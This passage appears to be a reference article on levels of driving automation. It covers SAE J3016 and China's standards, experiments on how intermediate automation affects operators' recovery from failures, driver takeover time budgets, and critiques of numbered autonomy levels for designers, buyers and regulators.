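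### The engaged feature and the designer's intention

SAE International grades the engaged feature, not the car, so one car may offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. Calling it "a Level 4 car" is misleading because only the parking feature operates at that level. The exception is a vehicle built to run without a driver on every trip, which has the same level as its feature.

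The level also records an intention. Manufacturers assign it from what they know about the design, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively identify or verify it. This has some surprising results:

- A car designed for Level 5 isn't automatically demoted to Level 4 if it meets a road it can't handle.
- A prototype taxi designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and sometimes intervenes.
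- A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user.

The rule is useful because, if the level depended on the driver's behaviour, a driver could end the duty to supervise by neglecting it. The rule also settles whether a machine's level changes from minute to minute with its operator's workload, which the ALFUS group left open. Under J3016, the level changes only when someone engages or disengages a feature.

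The drawback is that the level doesn't indicate how well the feature performs. It is a claim by the company that sells the feature, and a test drive can't confirm it, but evidence can still count against it. SAE International accepts denying a feature Level 4 status if it occasionally relies on a remote person for the fallback. Records of remote interventions could therefore show that a company has claimed too high a level.

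### Revisions from 2014 to 2021

According to SAE International's summary, the first edition, published in January 2014, defined only the top three levels in detail. It used the term "driving mode" for what later became the operational design domain. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) kept the names, numbers and distinctions between levels, but clarified Levels 0 to 2 and the taxonomy's scope. The 2018 edition added terms, corrected a few errors and explained what SAE International called "frequently misunderstood concepts".

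Simpler charts for the public accompanied the technical text, the first in 2016. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) presented a new chart for consumers and described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy", wording that the 2021 edition of J3016 advises against.

SAE International prepared the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The main changes were a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support, according to *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021). *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions* (Butcher, 2021) also lists the name "driver support" for Levels 1 and 2 and the definition of a failure mitigation strategy. Under this edition, a vehicle built to run with nobody in the driver's seat can still be Level 3 rather than Level 4, provided that a remote person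 can receive its requests and notice evident failures.

*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how the standard gradually widened from a common technical vocabulary to include the roles people play.

### The wording of September 2026

The 2026 edition replaces the short level names with descriptions that make the human's part explicit:

| Level | Name in 2021 | Description in 2026, slightly shortened |
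|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | No driving automation |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver support for steering or speed; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Driver support for steering and speed; the driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Automated driving under defined conditions; a human has to drive after an alert or evident malfunction |
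| 4 | High driving automation | Automated driving under defined conditions; no human driving needed to mitigate risk |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Automated driving under all conditions in which humans can drive |

Research published the same year supports SAE International's decision to make the levels easier to tell apart. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that the levels influence which cars people buy, and that there is a gap between how clear the taxonomy is and how well its audiences understand it.

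The old names mostly indicated degree. A driver can't tell from "partial" or "high" whether to watch the road, and "conditional" would fit Level 4 as well as Level 3, since both depend on conditions. The new descriptions state the important boundary between Levels 2 and 3 plainly. The Level 4 description also distinguishes between mitigating risk, which doesn't require a human, and completing the trip, which may require a human to drive, for instance when the motorway ends.

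A remaining weakness is that the descriptions mention "defined conditions" at Levels 3 and 4 but not at Levels 1 and 2. Under the 2021 definitions, features at the lower levels also have limited domains, and they don't have to enforce the limits themselves. The driver therefore has to know where a Level 2 system doesn't work, but a driver who reads only the new summaries could conclude that it works everywhere.

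The parallel document that ISO publishes with SAE International has been under revision since August 2023.

### The Chinese grading standard

China defines its own six levels in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), or GB/T 40429-2021. The standard took effect in March 2022 and is recommended but not mandatory. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules as of 21 November 2026, still relies on the standard's definitions and describes them as broadly parallel to SAE's.

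*自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (天天值得买, 2026), a Chinese article, describes the levels and their requirements. It was published in June 2026 and presents the standard as forthcoming, but the content it describes is from the 2021 text. Levels 3 to 5 have almost the same names as SAE's 2021 levels. The lower levels are called "emergency assistance" (Level 0), "partial driver assistance" (Level 1) and "combined driver assistance" (Level 2).

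The Chinese Level 0 differs in substance from the one in J3016. In J3016, Level 0 means that no system performs any part of the driving task on a sustained basis, so a car from 1960 qualifies. The Chinese Level 0 describes a system that senses the surroundings and warns the driver or intervenes briefly, such as one that keeps a car from drifting out of its lane. The 1960 car has no such system, so it doesn't seem to fit.

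The difference at Level 3 matters more for safety. If the user of a Chinese Level 3 system doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system itself has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. J3016 allows this but doesn't require it. A traffic-jam feature that switched off some time after an unanswered request could therefore be at Level 3 under J3016 and still fail the Chinese requirement. The Chinese text requires "appropriate" measures to reduce risk but doesn't specify them.

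Under the 2021 edition of SAE J3016, features at Levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately when the driver asks. At Levels 4 and 5 the system may delay, for example until the car is through a tight bend, and some vehicles have no controls for a human to take. 天天值得买 also reports that the Chinese standard lets drivers ask the system to release control at every level, but it wrongly says that SAE has no such provision.

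### A taxonomy and not a safety standard

J3016 is a taxonomy, so it classifies products but doesn't set requirements that they can fail, as a safety standard does. Suppose one traffic-jam system reliably brakes for motorcycles and another often misses them. Both are at Level 3 if they leave the same role to the user, so a buyer can't tell from the level which one misses motorcycles. According to SAE International, critics may say that a feature doesn't meet the definition of Level 4, but they can't conclude from this that it is "non-compliant" or "unsafe".

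Chinese regulators define the levels in one standard, GB/T 40429-2021, and set safety requirements for Levels 3 and 4 in another, GB 44721-2026, which is mandatory and takes effect in July 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need safety measures throughout a product's life and must run simulation, field and road tests. The standard exempts automated parking systems. Another mandatory standard covers Level 2 from January 2027, with rules on functions, data recording and user training, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

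A manufacturer's choice of level therefore has consequences that J3016 doesn't attach to it. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, guidance issued by China's Supreme People's Court in September 2026 also provides remedies for false or misleading statements about a car's level of automation.

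## Testing what intermediate levels do to the human operator

A Level 3 car may depend on its user to take over at short notice. J3016 assigns that role but doesn't show that people can perform it. The same is true of any scale whose middle levels leave part of the work to a person. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, for instance, assumes that the operator understands the computer's plan well enough to veto a bad one. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested such assumptions by having people work with automation, then making something fail and measuring what happens.

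### Two claims about the middle of a scale

Supporters of intermediate levels argue that they keep the operator involved. For example, an operator who chooses which valve to close during a leak has to know where the leak is and how the pressure is changing, so they can carry on if the computer fails. If they have only watched the computer choose, they may notice the failure late and then not know what to do. This difficulty in taking over is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and it can affect anyone who supervises a machine, from a pilot to a person overseeing an AI agent.

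The rival claim is that middle levels create this problem, because the computer does so much that the operator has little reason to pay attention but is still responsible for the rest. Someone who guides the arm by hand has to follow what it is doing, and at the top level the design doesn't rely on a person at all.

Both claims could be true, because the first compares the middle levels with higher ones and the second compares them with manual work. An operator might recover from a failure faster at a middle level than at a high one, but more slowly than someone who had been doing the job by hand.

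A test of both claims therefore needs at least three conditions: manual work, a middle level and a high level. People do the same task in each, the automation fails without warning, and the researcher measures how well they continue by hand. To measure situation awareness, the researcher can pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask people what the pressure was and where it was heading. On these measures, people at the middle level should do better than those at the high level if the first claim is right, and worse than those working manually if the second is right.

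### Endsley and Kaber's experiment

Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They wrote a ten-level scale covering four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Each level assigns each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels, and the automation failed several times.

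The results depended on which function the computer took over:

- Implementing: people gained most from automation here, but only while it worked. When it failed, those who had not been implementing the actions themselves recovered worse.
- Generating options: a person and a computer working together did significantly worse than either did alone.
- Selecting an option: people had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer selected, but performance improved only slightly.

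The result for generating options counts against middle levels, since sharing a function is the most literal kind of middle level and was the worst arrangement here. Opponents of middle levels would expect people to understand less when a computer decides, but the result for selecting doesn't fit that expectation. Perhaps people who no longer had to choose had more attention left for the displays.

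Only the finding about implementing clearly shows the out-of-the-loop problem. It also suggests that an operator who may have to guide the undersea manipulator after a failure should guide it some of the time during normal operation.

Kaber, Onal and Endsley published another experiment in 2000, this time with a telerobot, which a person controls from a distance. As automation increased, routine performance tended to improve and workload to fall, but people's situation awareness and their performance after a failure got worse.

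### Combining 18 experiments

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the pattern in the telerobot experiment as general in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of them and Huiyang Li had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

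To compare such different experiments, they first ranked the systems by how automated they were. They used the four functions from the 2000 revision of Sheridan's scale, which run from acquiring information to implementing an action. A system counted as more automated if it had a higher level for the same function, automated a later function, or both. As with other profiles, some pairs can't be ranked this way, but none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

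The team then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau for each experiment. It looks at every pair of conditions and asks whether the more automated one had the better result:

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares low, middle and high automation, which makes three pairs of levels. If performance rises at each step, all three pairs agree and tau is 1. If performance is best at the middle level and worst at the low level, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 0.33. The team treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties, which need an adjusted formula. Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so an average of −0.34 doesn't mean that performance fell by 34%.

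The table gives the averages and the figures for the two experiments above:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | 1999 control task | 2000 telerobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | +0.03 | −0.41 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 | +0.80 | −0.78 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | +0.60 | −0.63 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The benefit for routine performance is well supported. The fall in situation awareness is only just significant, even with a one-sided test. The printed p-value for workload, 0.056, seems to be a mistake, because the twelve individual results give about 0.11. The apparent fall in workload could therefore easily be chance.

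The two experiments in the last columns share two authors but have opposite results for workload and situation awareness. The 1999 workload figure is also hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's own finding that workload fell when the computer selected the option. A single correlation across all the levels can't show which function caused a change.

The meta-analysis also includes a separate analysis of six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In these, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests that people recover much better if they still make the choice themselves. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and both shared authors with the meta-analysis.

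The team concluded that no middle level is clearly best, because each increase in automation seems to carry some extra risk. But their data don't quite rule out a best level in the middle. Suppose recovery were best at the middle of three levels, second best at the low level and worst at the high level. Recovery would then rise with automation in one pair of levels and fall in the other two, giving a tau of −0.33, almost exactly their average. A correlation that measures a steady trend can't distinguish a gradual decline from a peak in the middle, so the claim about middle levels has to be tested separately for each task.

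### Four studies in nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to skilled people doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, which tested air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect.

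Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four earlier studies in nuclear power plant simulators.

In a 1998 study, experts classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classification by measuring how often and for how long automatic devices were active. They could get almost any classification depending on the formula they used, and researchers can't measure the effect of more automation without knowing which scenarios have more of it.

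In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half its reactor power, and the operators helped when systems failed. Experts searched the records for moments when crews had lost track of the plant and identified 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these cases and concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. The study was also meant to test displays and staffing, among other things, so it was more an exploration than a controlled test of automation levels.

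The other two studies examined software that guides operators through written procedures and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning give several possible reasons: the participants were mostly engineers, not licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they didn't have to use the software. But their summary table lists the participants as licensed operators.

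Jamieson and Skraaning published the last and most important study in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator, by hand and with three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and performance in dealing with a failure didn't change significantly. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

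### Did the right thing fail?

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues argue that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the simulated failure was a valve in the plant's pressure relief system that didn't close, while the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect is about people who lose automated help they have come to depend on, or who get wrong advice from it. If the help still works, more of it may well make a stuck valve easier to deal with.

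Wickens and colleagues also point out that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare the benefit of automation with its cost. In an earlier table, Jamieson and Skraaning had listed the crews' unchanged performance under routine work, but in 2019 they presented it as performance after a failure. The failure was in the plant, and the software was working normally. If the earlier label is right, the result is evidence against the expected benefit of automation, but not about its cost.

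The measure of situation awareness is another weakness. The operators rated how important various readings were, but a test of situation awareness should also measure whether they knew what the readings were. An operator may know that the state of a relief valve matters without knowing whether it is open, so the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant.

The study also included only eight crews, which may be too few to reveal a moderate effect. A non-significant result from so small a sample is compatible with either no effect or one that matters for safety.

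The operators' opinions support the other side. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the crews experienced more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, and that the difference was statistically significant. They give this less weight because measured performance didn't fall. Wickens and colleagues think it deserves more, because the questions the crews answered came closest to what the study was about. Opinions can't establish that performance would suffer, but experienced operators may notice a risk that a few simulated faults don't reveal.

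Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and still concluded that designers lack good evidence for the effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues nearly agree on that narrower point, since they also call the question open.

The laboratory experiments can show that automation causes a change, because the task stays the same while the level of automation varies. But most participants were students who had practised briefly, and an hour's session can't show what happens to a skill after six months without use. The nuclear experiments show that trained crews don't always do worse with more automation, but not that these crews would cope if the procedure software left out a step.

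A better test would use licensed crews and let the software itself fail. The software might recommend the wrong valve once, without warning, after a long period of good advice. One failure per crew would be best, since people who have seen one tend to watch for the next. The test would also need more crews, a measure of routine performance and questions for the crews about the current state of the plant.

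*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) also studied a complex control task. Workload fell as automation increased, both in normal conditions and during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. A middle level gave much of the benefit and might cost less to build, which is a sound reason to choose it but is unrelated to keeping operators engaged.

### How long a driver needs

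Drivers have years of practice at driving but, unlike a nuclear crew, usually no special training in supervising automation, which they have to do at Level 2. At Level 3, they have to take over on request.

The evidence on Level 2 is mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also find that drivers look away from the road much more often, but the findings on this are mixed too. A designer therefore can't assume that asking drivers to supervise will keep their eyes on the road.

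At Level 3, researchers can measure the problem in seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review research on how two intervals affect the outcome. The takeover time is how long the driver takes to resume control after a request. The time budget is how long the car gives the driver to do so. Whatever is left over is the buffer:

buffer = time budget − takeover time

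Suppose a car alerts its driver to take over ten seconds before it reaches a closed lane. A driver who takes the wheel after four seconds has six left to check the mirrors and change lanes, while one who takes nine seconds has only one left. Both took over in time, and takeover times alone don't show how long each had left to act. A quick grab at the wheel may also be less safe than a slower, better-informed response.

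UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, according to *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025). Earlier studies had suggested that about seven seconds might be enough. Ten seconds is often enough for a driver doing something undemanding, but a sudden obstacle, city traffic or an absorbing task may require more time. Hua and colleagues find no generally accepted threshold for a safe takeover.

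The rule also requires the car to recognise problems early. The regulation first limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour, and later amendments raised the limit to 130. A car travels about 167 metres in ten seconds at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one. To give the full warning before an obstacle without slowing down, a car at the new limit has to recognise the obstacle more than twice as far ahead. It can't give that much warning of a burst tyre, however good its sensors are.

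*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) provides the most useful recent evidence on how drivers use the time they have to take control. The study varied traffic density and gave drivers memory tasks in which they compared each new item with an earlier one. A buffer of about five to six seconds consistently gave the best safety and comfort, and drivers preferred a fairly steady buffer whatever the traffic or memory task.

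The study therefore proposes that a car predict how long its driver will need and then add the preferred buffer. With a buffer of 5.5 seconds, a driver who needs three seconds would get 8.5, and a driver who needs eight would get 13.5. By this standard, ten seconds is enough for drivers who take over within about 4.5 seconds. A slower driver can still take over within the ten seconds, but with less than the preferred buffer. Seven seconds would be enough only for those who take over within 1.5.

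The proposal depends on a good prediction. If the prediction is three seconds but the driver needs eight, an 8.5-second budget leaves only half a second to spare. A fixed minimum protects against some of these errors, so a car could use the prediction to lengthen the ten seconds but never to shorten them. The method still needs testing in more varied conditions and on real roads, where a driver may have gone weeks without a request.

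No time budget for taking over is long enough for every user. Hua and colleagues describe studies in which people slept, left the driver's seat or used the system while under the influence. Someone asleep on the back seat won't take over within ten or even twenty seconds, so the car needs a way to reduce the risk by itself, as the Chinese definition of Level 3 requires. Hua and colleagues also note that little is known about how safely Level 3 cars perform in everyday use.

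## Judging whether numbered levels help designers, buyers and regulators

Experiments can show how people perform at a particular level of automation, but not whether numbered levels are the right tool for designing a system, choosing a car or writing a law. Critics have argued that levels fail designers, buyers and regulators.

Some of these criticisms concern faults in a scale, and others concern its misuse. A fault remains even if everyone reads the definitions correctly. For example, J3016 puts an airport shuttle and a city taxi at the same level. Calling a whole car "Level 4" because its parking feature qualifies is misuse, since J3016 advises against it. Better explanations can reduce misuse but can't repair a fault. But if most people misread a scale in the same way, its design is probably part of the cause.

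### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

The Defense Science Board, a group of independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, was an early critic of autonomy levels. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon abandon them and stop debating how to define them. The Board found that the armed services, and even groups within one service, had spent time and money on competing definitions, and that the resulting studies were of little help to designers and in some ways harmful.

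One objection to numbered levels is that a vehicle doesn't have a single level. A drone on patrol may hold its course without help while a person decides where to point its camera, so its steering is at a high level and its camera control is at a low one. Both levels can change when the drone prepares to land.

The Board also objected to roadmaps that use levels as milestones, as the Pentagon's drone roadmaps had done. A programme that must reach level 6 by a certain year will work on the functions that level 6 requires, and may neglect the displays that operators need. The Board blamed this approach for brittle designs, which work well in expected conditions but need extra staff in others.

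The Board thought the planners had misread Sheridan. Engineers could use his levels to describe how a person and a computer were sharing the work at one point in a mission, but planners treated them as increasingly difficult stages that a vehicle should progress through. Sheridan later made a similar point, explaining that levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", according to *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, Communications of the ACM, 2020).

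The roadmaps therefore misused Sheridan's scale. But the Board's first objection is also valid against any scale that gives a whole vehicle one number, such as the autonomous control levels. A profile for each phase of the mission would fix this problem. The claim that levels caused brittle designs is harder to assess, because a programme can neglect its operators without using levels.

### Three views of a drone

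The Board proposed that designers look at a system from three angles instead:

- Who uses the automation? It may help the person operating the vehicle, the leader of a team with several vehicles, or the commander of the whole mission.
- When do they use it? The division of work may change between preparation, the main part of the mission and the return.
- What might more autonomy cost elsewhere? The Board lists five trade-offs, each with a typical benefit and a typical unintended result.

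| Trade-off | Benefit | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance or resilience | More precise results in familiar situations | Failure in unfamiliar ones |
| Efficiency or thoroughness | Less computing | The system keeps following a wrong plan |
| Central or distributed control | People at a suitable rank make each decision | Coordination takes a lot of work |
| Local or global view | The detail suits the area | Too much data and slower decisions |
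| Short-term or long-term goals | Operators trust the system | Cooperation breaks down |

The Predator drone illustrates several of these. It collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort through it, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The Board also linked 30% of the Predator's operating costs to having people handle take-off and landing. An autonomy level for the aircraft would reveal neither problem, because the analysts aren't part of the aircraft.

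The Board's example of small drones for soldiers shows how the three views work together. Two people often operate such a drone, one flying it and the other watching the video. The Board thought existing software could let one part-time operator handle several drones. A soldier would ask the software to look for a certain type of object in an area, and it would plan the flight and raise an alert when it found one.

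In the first view, this helps the operator directly and the team leader indirectly, by freeing a soldier. In the second, it changes the search but not necessarily the launch. In the third, there is a risk that a new type of vehicle might pass unnoticed, because the software recognises only the objects its programmers have modelled and nobody is watching the video any more. Describing the same project as "Raise the drone from level 3 to level 5" would not prompt anyone to ask about that vehicle.

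The framework also has weaknesses. It produces no score, so a buyer can't use it to rank two drones. The Board acknowledged that designers would have to develop a formal measure of brittleness before they could balance performance against resilience. The report also swaps the descriptions of two trade-offs between its list and its table. The Board offered the framework only as a starting point, and Husar and Stracener (2015) tried to develop it further. Schuette's later Pentagon briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, repeated the recommendation to adopt the three views, but numbered levels for drones continued to appear, as in the Mitchell Institute's 2022 framework.

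### Interdependence at the pipeline

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues call levels of autonomy "incomplete and insufficient" for designing complex teams of people and machines. Their main reason is interdependence, meaning that what one team member can do often depends on what another does. A scale that assigns each task to either the person or the machine leaves out how they help each other during the task.

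Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, develop an alternative called interdependence analysis. In outline, a designer does the following:

1. Split the job into steps and list what each step requires.
2. Judge whether each team member could do the step alone reliably, unreliably, only with help, or not at all.
3. Judge what the others could add, which may be nothing, speed, reliability, or help without which the step would fail.
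4. Choose which kinds of help the design should support, and work out what the team members need to know about each other to provide it.

Suppose a designer applies this to the undersea arm that closes a valve on a leaking pipeline. Debris lies between the arm and the valve, and the operator's control stick gives no sense of how hard the arm is turning. The results might look like this:

| Step | Computer alone | What the operator can add | Operator alone | What the computer can add |
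|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the leak | Unreliable | Reliability, by checking the video | Unreliable | Reliability, by checking the pressure |
| Choose a valve | Unreliable | Reliability, by knowing which customers lose supply | Reliable | Speed, by listing the valves |
| Move past the debris | Only with help | Essential help, by giving a path | Reliable | Speed, on clear stretches |
| Turn the valve | Reliable | Nothing | Only with help | Essential help, by limiting the force |

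Neither the computer nor the operator can do the whole job alone. A fully autonomous arm would fail at the debris, and an operator controlling the arm manually might break the valve. A designer who thought only in levels could easily miss the risk to the valve, because level 1, manual control, seems available whenever a person is willing to take over.

Designers can also use the table to derive requirements for the display and controls. To help at the debris, the operator has to see where the arm is, know which way it will move next, and be able to give it a new path. Johnson and his co-workers call these three conditions observability, predictability and directability. An arm rated level 5 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale keeps that rating even if its display and controls meet none of them.

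The main drawback of the method is the effort it takes. This example needs 16 judgements for four steps and two team members, so a job with 50 steps would need 200, and more if a second operator joined. Two designers could disagree about many of them. The table also has no short form, so it can't replace a level in a contract or a news report. But a designer could use it to decide how to share the work and then use levels to summarise the decision for others.

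### The debate of 2018

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the subject in 2018. According to EE World, it opened with a paper by David Kaber, who wrote the ten-level scale of 1999 with Endsley. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises the issue and restates his position, which lies between those of the critics and the defenders. Kaber would keep levels but add a detailed account of how people respond to each one. For the SAE levels, this would cover the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, in normal operation and when something goes wrong.

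Jamieson and Skraaning replied that researchers don't have the data for this and probably never will. The scale of the task supports them, since six levels, three measures and two conditions require 36 predictions for a single kind of road and driver. Distinguishing three densities of traffic and two age groups raises the number to 216. Jamieson and Skraaning also argued against keeping levels until researchers have something better, because a tool that predicts badly may mislead designers of dangerous plants.

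Their evidence from practice is striking but inconclusive. Several airlines had written policies that defined fixed levels of cockpit automation, but dropped them after gaining experience. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which can't all be ranked on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software architect from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone had found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience shows a problem with using a single scale, but a profile with a separate level for each feature might have worked. The workshop shows only that one group of engineers hadn't found levels useful.

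Jamieson and Skraaning also listed questions that levels had not helped them answer when they worked on highly automated nuclear plants. One was whether operators should deal with many separate automatic devices or with one program that represents them all. Another was whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Designers could answer these questions differently for two control rooms at the same level.

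Endsley accepted part of this criticism. Kaber summarises her as arguing that levels are useful but designers need a broader model. Her model treats the level as one choice among several, alongside the design of the interface. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she explains that the other choices matter because the out-of-the-loop problem gets worse as automation becomes more reliable. She calls this the automation conundrum. A designer can respond by lowering the level, but also by improving the display or giving the operator a more active part in the work. *From Here to Autonomy* builds such measures into the model.

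Wickens (2017) offers a stronger defence in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can answer some of Kaber's concerns. The simple version predicts the lumberjack effect, although the nuclear experiments left open whether this applies to trained crews. Even without exact numbers, the prediction can be a useful reminder for designers to plan for a failure before raising the level. The elaborate version has to account for sudden changes in how people respond between one level and the next.

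Other contributors doubted that levels help with anything beyond classification. Mary Cummings took this view, according to Kaber, and proposed that designers start from the kind of expertise a task requires. Neelam Naikar objected that levels record who does a task but not who could do it. The pipeline table also shows who could do each task, which the team needs to know if the operator or the computer fails.

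By 2019 Kaber had assigned the methods to different stages of a project. The 1999 levels belong at the concept stage, when designers consider which functions a machine could take over. Interdependence analysis comes later, when they know more about what each team member can do and have a prototype to test. This is a reasonable compromise, because a team still deciding whether to build an undersea arm can't say where the debris will be, but it can discuss whether the operator should approve each action.

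### What drivers understand

A car buyer needs less detail than a designer and has less time to read definitions. In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues tested whether simpler terms would help. In July 2018, 292 experienced drivers completed an online survey in which 111 read the SAE terms and definitions and 181 read a simplified set with six categories. The average age was over 60 in both groups.

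For each category, the survey asked which of four tasks the driver would perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. Each task that someone correctly ticked or left blank earned one point, so the maximum was 4 and random ticking would earn 2 on average. The researchers tried up to three wordings of each simplified term and compared the best one with the closest SAE level:

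| Simplified term | Average score | Closest SAE level | Which set scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention technology | 3.05 | 0 | SAE |
| Assisted driving | 3.52 | 1 | Simplified |
| Supervised driving | 2.65 | 2 | No significant difference |
| Self-driving test vehicle | 2.53 | 3 | Simplified |
| Conditional self-driving | 1.62 | 4 | SAE |
| Driverless | 3.06 | 5 | No significant difference |

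The simplified set did better in two comparisons and worse in two, even though choosing its best wording gave it an advantage. The average score across the categories was 2.77, not far above what random ticking would produce. People understood the ends of the scale best, so Seppelt and colleagues suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* presents this as a solution until better education is available.

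The very low score for "conditional self-driving" may be partly due to the question. The definition described technology that does all the driving in limited conditions, "e.g., highway only". Someone who imagined a whole trip could reasonably tick "steer", because the driver has to steer before and after the motorway. The SAE definition of Level 4 was longer and harder to read, but it stated that the user is not expected to respond to a request to intervene. The result suggests that a definition should state the person's role, as the 2026 edition of J3016 does.

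The comparison is less useful at Level 3, because the SAE definition describes an ordinary user who responds to requests to take over, while the simplified one describes a professional who supervises a prototype. The choice between "driving" and "riding" also leaves out Level 3, where a user may read a book but has to take over when an alarm sounds. That user is riding now and may be driving ten seconds later, so a binary label would help only if the car also explained when the label would change.

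The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied brand names instead. In a 2019 survey of about 2,000 drivers, it asked what they thought was safe with five Level 2 systems, giving them only the systems' names. About 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the other four. In 2022 the institute surveyed regular users of three systems. More than half of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 12% of ProPILOT Assist users.

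All these systems required supervision and were at the same level, so the level can't explain the differences between them. The names, the advertising and the way the cars behave are more likely causes, although the cars may also attract different kinds of buyers. The SAE definitions would have corrected the misunderstanding for anyone who read them. The IIHS studies are therefore evidence that a correct level doesn't help drivers who never learn it or don't know what it means.

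Professionals also misuse the terms. A survey by the market research firm J.D. Power and two partners asked people to define a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and marked their answers against J3016. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in Streetsblog's *We’re Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* that J3016 rejects the term "self-driving" and doesn't allow "fully automated" for Level 4. The survey therefore marked one wrong answer as right. Koopman concluded that if three expert organisations couldn't apply the levels, consumers had little chance.

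A dashboard message such as "keep watching the road" would be more useful to drivers than a level number or better training, which is the usual proposal. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (2019) notes that pilots' standard training now covers how people and automation affect each other. But pilots train for their job and take regular tests, while someone can buy a car with a Level 2 system and drive it home the same day. Drivers also need to know the level of whichever feature is on at the moment, and a brochure can't show them that.

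### Do the levels serve developers?

Regulators decide which technologies to permit and where, so they may need information that engineers and drivers don't ask for. *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Stayton and Stilgoe, 2020) argues that levels written to help engineers now benefit developers far more than the public. Numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes more autonomy always look like progress along a single path. A company can then present its product as the next step and ask the government to remove obstacles to it, without showing that a city needs it.

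Stayton and Stilgoe also object that the levels leave out the conditions that make automation work. Their examples are Waymo's cars on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on separate tracks at Heathrow Airport, both at Level 4. A city that chose the shuttles would need land, construction and probably public money for the tracks, and the level doesn't reflect those needs.

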